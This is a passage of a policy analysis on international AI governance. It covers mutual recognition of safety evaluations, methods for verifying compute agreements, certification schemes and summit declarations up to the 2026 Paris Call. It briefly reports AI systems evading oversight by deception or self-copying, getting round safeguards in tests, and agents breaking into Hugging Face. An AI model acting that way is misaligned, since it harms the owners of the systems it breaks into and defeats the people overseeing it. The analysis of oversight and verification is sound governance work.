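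Countries can also share raw results, provided they report the uncertainty. The success rates of 30% and 15% differ by 15 percentage points, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 0 to 30 points. The Canadian institute recommends reporting such intervals for almost every evaluation. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

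Officials in France can also judge the assessor's competence remotely. The code's indicative qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Britain could help by accrediting evaluators against an agreed standard. The Canadian institute would also have evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters here because the developer pays them.

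France and California can't rely on Britain to decide how much risk they should accept. Neither has set a limit for this kind of study, but two hypothetical rules show how their decisions could differ. A French rule might restrict a model if the best estimate of its effect is above 20 percentage points. This model's is 15, so it would pass. A Californian rule might require the developer to show that the effect is below 20 points even at the top of the confidence interval. Here the top is about 30, so the model would fail. With the same success rates, the evaluator would have needed about 520 people in each group, instead of 60, for the model to pass the Californian rule.

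Both governments used the same correct figures. They disagree about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and better testing won't settle that. They could also differ for practical reasons. A country that screens all orders for synthetic DNA might tolerate a model that would be too dangerous in a country that doesn't.

Classified details can't be shared freely either. If the British graders judged the plans using secret knowledge about why past weapons programmes failed, Britain could share the verdict but not the reasons for it. For secret test material, the Canadian institute suggests a partial solution of explaining how the material was made and checked, perhaps with some harmless artificial examples. It also says trusted governments could see more than the public under suitable controls, and it names the network's members among the institutions that might receive sensitive findings.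 France would benefit from this, but a country outside the network might get only the public summary.

Partial recognition is the likely outcome. The AI Office could accept the study as evidence instead of repeating it, but still decide for itself whether the developer has managed the risk. This would save the developer weeks of work with dangerous material, and fewer people would handle the test questions.

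### Proposals at the UN

At the July 2026 dialogue, Costa Rica's co-chair proposed "minimal viable interoperability", which covers shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. She wanted progress on all of these before the next dialogue in 2027. Recognition depends on this groundwork because the AI Office can't decide whether to accept the British study until it understands what the evaluators measured.

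Incident reports may be the easiest item to agree on. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates told the same session that no legal duty connects the different systems for tracking AI failures, so regulators in one country may never hear what went wrong in another. A common reporting form would partly fix this without requiring anyone to accept a foreign judgement. California's clause is some evidence that reporting is easier to agree on, since it accepts another authority's rules only for incident reporting.

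The adviser also warned that a single standard could become the lowest common denominator, and she preferred "selective and deliberate compatibility" on the parts that matter most. Brazil's representative insisted that compatible frameworks must not restrict a state's right to make its own rules. A state could hold either position and still accept foreign test results. But both positions are hard to reconcile with accepting foreign rules, or with an EU data protection official's hope that the same basic safety rules would apply everywhere, as they do in aviation.

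Many countries worry instead that they would have nothing to offer in exchange. Costa Rica's co-chair said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. By those figures, two countries produced 88% of the models. She argued that countries with so much computing power also influence which tests count and whose institutions may certify that a model is safe. Mutual recognition could make this imbalance worse, because most states would accept certificates and hardly any would issue them. Latvia proposed training and support so that every country can take part in evaluation "as an equal partner". This would take years, and in the meantime a small state may be better off with a foreign certificate than with no assurance.

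Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, offer the most concrete plan. They propose templates for recognition, minimum rules on documentation, and a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. The templates would be of little use without the common framework. As they acknowledge, states don't negotiate binding texts at the Global Dialogue, so governments would have to adopt even a finished template elsewhere.

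### Objections

Critics can say that under mutual recognition the weakest assessor sets the standard, because a developer with a dubious model will look for the most lenient assessor. At the UN session, the organisation's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described a similar danger under today's fragmented rules, since developers can already move to places with weaker oversight. Mutual recognition would add to this danger by letting a developer use a lenient assessment from abroad in its home country.

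Besides inspecting one another's assessors, as the Common Criteria members do, countries could repeat some foreign evaluations at random. If a country repeated one in five evaluations and always noticed a faulty one, an assessor who had approved ten dangerous models would have a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of escaping detection. But there are few frontier models, and an assessor who had approved only two dangerous ones would escape detection 64% of the time. For the most capable models, the receiving country should therefore probably repeat at least part of every evaluation, which gives up some of the savings but keeps most of the protection.

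Developers fear that their trade secrets will leak. Recognition should reduce this danger, since one national evaluator would inspect the model instead of twenty. But the other nineteen governments will want to see evidence, and each copy of a report can leak. Existing laws offer some protection. EU law requires the AI Office to keep developers' information confidential, and California lets developers black out trade secrets and national security information in the documents they publish. Developers who do so must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

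These rules protect secrets better than they help foreign regulators. A French official reading a Californian transparency report sees only what the developer chose to include. For recognition to work, the official would need confidential access to the full version, perhaps through the institutes' network. There is also a technical reason to keep test questions secret. Once they circulate, developers may train on them, even by accident, and the next model's score will mean very little.

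The third complaint is that models change faster than certificates. The European code already partly addresses this by letting a developer skip some of the work, including the search for external evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any design difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk. A recognition agreement could adopt the same rule, so that a certificate would also cover minor updates.

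The benchmark condition makes this shortcut nearly useless for frontier models, which developers release because they are more capable. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment, and several new models may have appeared by then.

Recognising the assessor would be more practical than recognising the certificate. Once France had accepted a British evaluator as competent in biological risk, the evaluator's findings on each new version of a model could count in France as soon as they were ready. Article 39 of the AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, and the EU could amend the Act to extend it to general-purpose models. Every new version would still need a new test, but governments would not have to repeat their negotiations, which took years for medicine factories.

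## How states could check and enforce compliance

France can accept a British evaluator's findings because it has little reason to think that the British government would order the evaluator to lie. China and the United States can't assume this about each other. Suppose an American institute certifies that a new model gives no real help with biological weapons. Chinese officials may consider the institute's staff competent but still wonder whether they tested the model that the company actually uses, whether the company has secretly trained a second model, and whether the US government would let the institute publish a bad result. Visits to the institute's laboratory, like those the Common Criteria members make, wouldn't answer these questions.

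*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors first have to confirm that a state's declared models and training runs are what the state claims. They then have to confirm that it has no undeclared ones, which is harder because it means proving that something doesn't exist. Unless inspectors can do both, a government that restricts its own developers has to trust its rival to be honest.

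### Registration, an audit and access to markets

As the first step in the IDAIS plan, the Beijing signatories wanted every country to immediately start a domestic register of AI models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. Governments can use a register to see which advanced systems exist within their borders. It also makes cheating easier to prove, since an unregistered run breaks the rule even if people disagree about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

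The international body that IDAIS proposed in Venice would first get states to adopt registration and other basic measures. Later, it could set standards for verification and use them to check that states apply their own safety frameworks. The Venice signatories suggest that states could enforce compliance among themselves, and their only example of a penalty is losing access to markets. That penalty was central to the earlier Beijing proposal, under which a country would have access to global markets only if its regulations passed an international audit. The Beijing signatories thought this would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that crosses a red line.

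This relies too much on audits. A country could pass an audit with an excellent law but too few inspectors to enforce it. The signatories also don't say who would conduct the audits or how a country that failed could rejoin.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out much of this before the Beijing meeting. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models.

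Suppose Chile wants its AI companies to sell abroad. It first has to write the organisation's minimum standards into Chilean law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, this means three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model that takes more than about 10^24 operations to train, and would have to tell the regulator in advance about the data and the hardware. Companies that train such models would need a licence of their own, which would depend on good security and a clean record. So would data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They could serve only licensed companies and would have to report customers who train frontier models. (The threshold for models now looks low, at a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, but its designers expected to adjust it.)

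The organisation then examines whether the law meets the standards and whether Chile can reliably enforce it. Chile remains responsible for inspecting the companies. If it lacks the experts, it can ask the organisation to monitor the companies on its behalf, but only Chile can punish them.

If Chile fails certification, certified countries stop importing products whose supply chains include Chilean AI. They can also refuse to sell it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that Peru would risk its own certificate by continuing to buy from Chile. Governments usually prefer to leave costly punishment to others, but under this condition a government that wanted to spare Chile would have to get the rules changed. However, if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

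This gives certified countries a form of mutual recognition above a common minimum. Peru could rely on Chile's licences, even if the two countries' procedures differed, because someone had checked the Chilean authority that issues them.

The scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude anything built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, partly because private companies lead the field and arms control is slow. A certified government could therefore move a forbidden training run into its defence ministry. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), national AI frameworks also frequently exempt military and national security systems, and governments often regulate those systems through unpublished documents.

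### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues borrowed most of their design from three existing regimes.

| Regime | What it examines in each country | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well the state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | Whether the state follows the organisation's standards | Foreign ports detain its ships or turn them away |
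| Financial Action Task Force, against money laundering | Its laws, and how well the authorities apply them | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |
| Proposed International AI Organization | Its AI law, and whether it can enforce it | Import bans, and possibly no advanced chips |

In all three existing regimes, the international body only examines and reports. Governments and companies impose the consequences, which is quicker than referring a case to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action.

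A country can recover from a bad audit. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the country had to resolve a "significant safety concern", ICAO's term for a possible failure to oversee aviation properly. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz staff on site, while France, Britain and Singapore hosted free courses. ICAO later declared the problem solved, but the EU, which had banned Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, kept its ban for years afterwards.

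The help probably mattered as much as the threat. An AI organisation would find it hard to offer as much help, because most people with the necessary expertise work for a few private companies.

Trager and colleagues also give figures for the success of these regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Much of that improvement came from better aircraft. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering rules rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that countries adopted the rules, but Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. They also cite a study that offers better support, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

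The comparison with aviation and shipping is weakest at the border. An aircraft from a banned airline has to land and a ship has to dock, but nothing about a car part will show that an engineer in an uncertified country used a local AI model to design it. A customs officer could enforce a ban on foreign frontier models much more easily than a ban on everything those models helped make.

### What each method can show

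An inspector could use several kinds of evidence. The table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues with those in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it can show | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | How many declared chips there are and whether they stay there | Using chips that inspectors don't know about | Possible now, if states allow access |
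| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any kind of violation | Choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest | Simple, with precedents |
| Intelligence services | Hidden sites or projects | Keeping the secret well | In use, but other states can't easily check the findings |
| Records of training runs, partly re-run | Whether chips did the work the operator declared | Faking records | Needs computers that both sides trust |
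| Devices attached to chips | Whether data traffic or power use fits the declared work | Disguising one kind of work as another | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Functions built into chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Extracting the chip's secret key | Needs research, and insecure chips may need replacing |

Audits of developers can add detail about how a company works, but only for the models that auditors get to see.

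Inspectors could check records of training runs much as auditors check a company's accounts. Suppose an agreement forbids unregistered runs above 10^25 operations, and a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. A forbidden run would need about 7 million chip-hours, roughly what the whole centre can supply in 30 days. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a random sample of that work to check that the results match. If they can account for 95% of the month's chip-hours, 360,000 remain unexplained, and a secret run at that rate would take more than a year and a half.

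However, 20 centres with the same gap would together have enough for one secret run a month. Because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Better training methods may also let a developer build an equally dangerous model with far fewer operations and stay under the limit.

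Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions, but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. This approach would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it wouldn't stop a group of chips from running a dangerous model that already exists.

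Chips could also help show whether the institute tested the right model. Some already have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved. An evaluator could test a model there and confirm that the company uses the same files, without seeing them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Even if they did, the evaluator would only know that the score belonged to the right model. Baker and colleagues point out that someone would still have to decide whether the technical rule deals with the danger it was written for.

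Some of the methods are much closer to ready than others. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority needed years of research and development. Their most hopeful estimate was for one version of a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years. In a mid-2025 working draft without formal peer review, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had still not been built or stress-tested. Both teams say states could start with methods that rely on people, namely inspectors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

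States would catch more violations by using several methods together. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, three technical and three based on people. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), a state would escape all six 1.6% of the time. With just the three layers based on people, it would escape 12.5% of the time. The chance of escape would actually be higher than 12.5%, because those three layers aren't fully independent. A government that intimidates its engineers makes them less likely both to report a violation and to admit one in an interview.

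The main burdens of verification are hardware and access. States might have to replace insecure chips, install sensors and build separate computing centres that both sides trust. The Venice signatories wanted international funds for research on safety and verification to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Rival governments would probably find it harder to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres than to pay for the hardware.

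### States outside and models that nobody can recall

Losing access to markets is a serious threat to Chile but not to the United States or China. If both stayed outside an agreement, its members would have to ban products from the two countries that make nearly all notable models, which would probably hurt the members more than it hurt either country. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express from autumn 2026, notes that the United States, China and India did not sign September's call by 20 countries for human control of AI.

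Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and let others join later. Such a group could agree faster and share information more freely, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. Its power would depend on its members. A group that included the few countries that dominate the supply of specialised AI chips could withhold chips from outsiders who need them, unlike a group of countries that only buy AI.

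Open-weight models are a problem even if every state joins, because a trade ban can't reach copies people have already downloaded. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one. According to the column, Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Any effective check therefore has to come before a model's files are published, which is one reason to license training runs as well as products. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the files inside a closely guarded data centre so that inspectors can monitor every copy. A developer that publishes the files can't do this. States would have to forbid publishing models above some level of capability or accept that the agreement doesn't cover those models once they are published.

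### Trade law

WTO rules allow members to restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Members may also take action they consider necessary for their essential security. Trager and colleagues think AI import bans could meet these conditions, although they note that lawyers still debate whether trade law applies to AI.

A ban might have to pass the WTO's "necessity test". A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and then consider whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Suppose Canada bans a frontier model from an uncertified country because nobody has checked whether it helps with biological weapons. Canada would have a good case, since the aim is important, the ban keeps the model out of Canadian shops and offices, and Canada may have no other way to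 find out whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose Canada also bans accounting software from that country because the programmers used the model to write it. The software can't help anyone make a weapon, so the ban improves safety only by pressuring the other government. Canada could also test the software itself. This ban would be much harder to defend, but bans like it give the certification scheme most of its force. Trager and colleagues expect agreed international standards to strengthen the case for such bans. The standards probably would, though less so against a country that had never accepted them.

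### Inspections that expose secrets

The certification scheme protects companies' secrets by having each government inspect its own companies, so the international organisation sees the regulator's work but not the model. Rival states therefore still have to trust each other. The less Chinese inspectors can see of an American company, for example, the more China has to trust the American regulator.

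Even writing the standards can require secret knowledge. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the existing limit on training runs becomes ten times too high, but the regulator can't explain why the limit should fall without revealing the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could estimate progress from the computing power that models used and the scores they achieved, without learning the method. A state could also recommend a lower limit without explaining why, though other states would then have less reason to agree.

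The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem when states offered it intelligence about secret nuclear sites. It restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. States could also brief its director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect that such measures will help with AI but that some states will still refuse to share information.

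A chip used for verification that can report a violation might also be able to shut itself down, and whoever controls that function could use it against a competitor. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### The form of a binding agreement

International lawyers took up the question in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies issued public warnings. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, said in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that the time had come to negotiate treaties. She thinks lawyers can turn an agreed red line into fairly watertight rules, but that the political will is missing.

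She considers the IAEA an important model but also points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. Unannounced visits would suit data centres, because an operator with a week's warning could stop a forbidden run and alter the records. But Antarctica was an easier case, because no country keeps its most valuable industrial secrets there.

Vöneky also wants a treaty to cover fines and liability. Fines give companies a reason to follow the rules. Liability rules would determine who pays when an unregulated model causes deaths in another country, and she asks whether that should be the company, its state or both. If the state had to pay part of the damages, it would have a strong reason to inspect its developers properly, but also a reason not to sign the treaty.

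A framework convention would demand less at the start, because states would agree on aims and institutions first and add detailed protocols later. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's AI site, mentions this form alongside declarations and agreements between smaller groups of states. A framework convention suits red lines because states could revise the technical protocols without reopening the whole treaty. However, governments might join the convention, take the credit and never accept a binding protocol.

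The Indian Express column prefers several layers of oversight to a single treaty. National laws would bind developers, and states would agree on capability thresholds for testing before release. States would also have to report incidents across borders, and a scientific body would establish the facts. Only the most capable systems would face inspections like the IAEA's, based on monitoring computing power. The column argues above all that such a regime can't succeed without China. It also warns that consensus-based talks are too slow for AI. The UN's first expert group on cyber security met in 2004, and its successors took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms.

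Negotiations can go much faster, as in 1944, when 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month. But those governments had largely compatible interests in aviation, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests in AI are as close. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) expects a global agreement to take years and sees emergency channels between governments as the minimum in the meantime.

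The institution could also take different forms. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, discusses this question, starting with China's formal proposal of an AI organisation in July 2025. Trager and colleagues consider a UN agency, a partnership between governments and private bodies, and an independent non-profit like the one that manages internet domain names. Their scheme doesn't strictly need a treaty, because members would enforce it through their own trade laws. The United States could therefore join without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, but a later Congress could repeal the import bans as easily as any other law.

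## What groups of governments have agreed

Nearly all the joint texts on AI that groups of governments have signed are declarations, which no court can enforce. None is as ambitious as a certification scheme backed by import bans. Governments have still been careful about what they sign, and texts with more demanding commitments have usually had fewer signatories.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, the United States, China, India, 25 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't call any system or use unacceptable, and set no thresholds. They expected developers to test their models while governments developed their own ability to evaluate them. They also accepted that national policies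 would differ, as the Venice signatories did the following year, but proposed no way to connect those policies.

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before and after release. This promise was more useful than anything in the main declaration, but China wasn't part of the agreement.

Shortly before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of experts warned that governments were not on track to deal with AI that might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Philip Torr, one of the experts, wanted governments "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments", according to the University of Oxford (2024).

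In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU became more specific and described two severe dangers. A model might give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These dangers overlap with three of the five red lines that scientists had drawn in Beijing two months earlier, but the ministers treated them as risks to reduce and did not forbid anything. They also agreed to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025.

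China took part in the Seoul summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement. In a separate declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU supported "interoperability" between national frameworks, meaning roughly the ability to work together. The declaration doesn't commit anyone to accept foreign test results.

### How far companies kept their Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later, are stricter than anything the governments signed there. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish its policy by the Paris summit.

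METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. By that count, at least 8 of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. Zhipu AI was not among the 12, although its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. xAI's policy was a draft, and the company then missed its own deadline for a final version.

Publishing a policy is also the easiest promise to keep. The companies had agreed to be open about how they applied their policies, but Google published safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. No one had the authority to settle the dispute, because the commitments didn't create a body to judge complaints.

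The most demanding promise was that a company would not build a model whose risks it couldn't control. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, which arguably weakened this promise too. Anthropic could reply that it still sets thresholds and has changed only what it does about them when a competitor is ahead. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors, but it lets each company decide which risks are intolerable, so a company can move its threshold and still claim to be keeping the promise.

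### A treaty on human rights

The only binding text of this period, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, has little to do with frontier AI. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The convention binds a country only if it also ratifies it.

The convention requires each member to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest that any of the governments' texts comes to a red line. But because members only have to consider a ban, and each judges for itself what is incompatible, two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same surveillance system and both comply. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt their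 national security work.

### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers in Seoul had expected the Paris summit to discuss thresholds for severe risk, but the summit's main outcome, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), named no unacceptable risk and set no threshold. The statement covers only civil uses of AI, and its priorities include wider access, competition between companies, jobs and energy use. On frontier risks, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the Council of the European Union (2025) had sent its members the statement "to be adopted", so there was probably little room to add thresholds.

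The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 signatory countries, while Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis* gives 61. Both figures probably come from the list that the Élysée, the French president's office, gave the press. The first 58 entries on that list are countries, and the next three are UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission.

China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Europe 1 reports that JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry. Britain thought the statement did too little about AI's effect on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). It also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary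 from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have refused in order to defend what it had started at Bletchley. Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, accuses the organisers of turning from caution to "boosterism".

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 had nearly 90 signatories, including the United States, Britain and China. It focuses on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and relies on voluntary initiatives. Because it contains no prohibitions, thresholds or testing requirements, governments had little reason not to sign.

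### Military AI

The same month, a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI produced a more specific text. According to a Reuters report in Asia Financial, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. The signatories included South Korea, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

The signatories agreed on 20 principles, including that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI and that the chain of command should be clear. The principles also cover risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators, but none of the reported principles lets an outsider check the tests. States would share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

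About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the vaguer texts of the two earlier summits. The new document was also non-binding, but fewer countries endorsed it. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were still uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly, so the wording may not be the only reason.

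Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments wanted responsible limits but didn't want to be bound by them while their adversaries were not. The Dutch government signed anyway, probably because the principles prevent very little.

### The UN Global Dialogue

In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussions. States didn't negotiate or sign it, so it doesn't show what they would accept in a joint text.

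The recurring themes CADE lists are unequal access to AI, capacity building, human rights, children and international cooperation. They don't include red lines or capability thresholds. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, warned of a race to the bottom "whereby technological advances are pursued at any cost". His speech, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes European law as intervening only where a risk is "too high or unacceptable". He offered to share the EU's experience, but he didn't ask other countries to adopt the same limits or recognise European assessments. He mainly wanted independent evidence, because he thought the political debate had got ahead of it.

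The UN's scientific panel supplied some of that evidence. According to Brookings, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, argued that making policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Their position is odd, since both had publicly supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but it is probably right for a panel that needs governments of every kind to trust its findings.

Some participants in a later Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks too abstract. Under its present mandate, the Dialogue will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel's mandate lasts three years, so it may still be producing evidence after governments lose this forum for discussing it.

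Governments also signed texts with quite different aims that summer. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

### The September call

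Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier AI on 21 September 2026. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, said they were responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders also had more concrete reasons to worry, because AI systems had recently got round safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems.

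At its launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Nor did any country in Latin America or South Asia, and Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, so they evidently saw no conflict between promoting AI and asking for more control over it. The call remained open to other leaders.

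The leaders first demand that companies adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is close to the procedure in the Venice statement, except that the leaders address the demand to companies. A test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it, and the leaders didn't promise to pass laws that would allow this.

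The leaders also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They say countries in all regions should have access to "trusted evaluation". A signatory such as Moldova is unlikely to test frontier models itself, so it would rely on another country's findings. That would be one-way recognition, but the leaders don't say whose evaluations deserve trust or who decides.

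The boldest recommendation is that UN members explore creating a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Suppose that such an institution has set a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and an American company discovers during training that its new model is above it. The company, or its government, tells the institution, which calls a meeting. Other states hear about the model early and can warn their hospitals and power companies. Under the September call, crossing the threshold only leads to talks between governments, and the company doesn't have to stop training or delay the release while they meet. The Venice design requires the developer to submit a safety case to independent auditors once the threshold is crossed.

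The warning would also depend on countries that haven't signed, because the leading American and Chinese developers are outside the group. A few signatories have smaller developers, such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. As the Hindustan Times notes, the leaders set no thresholds, and governments would still have to negotiate them.

The English text of the proposal published by the President of the Republic of Finland doesn't call the standards binding, and the institution could "enable" verification by developing methods for others to use. News reports made the proposal sound stronger. Støre compared the institution with the IAEA, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks.

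António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call the same day and repeated its wording on the institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. He believed society is losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He told reporters that a world agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European rules and laws against hacking. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

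He is right that enforcement could begin much sooner than a treaty. It might be harder than he suggests, because hacking laws usually require intent, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. National enforcement also does little about a developer in a country that chooses not to enforce. But governments can do both, and heavy penalties at home would give companies a reason to want common rules abroad.

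### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and the rest by video. The meeting produced the text in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl calls it the Paris Declaration.

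Macron wrote that he had obtained "commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German news agency report, lists only six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the report doesn't name their countries among the signatories. No EU official was on the list of participants.

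France was the only signatory country that had not already backed the September call, so the important addition was the companies. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven took part and that the Élysée announced their signatures. Libnanews and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) both report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among them. Governments and companies signed the same text in Paris, whereas they had signed separate texts in Seoul.

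ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, building on the international network of AI safety institutes.
- Evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control.
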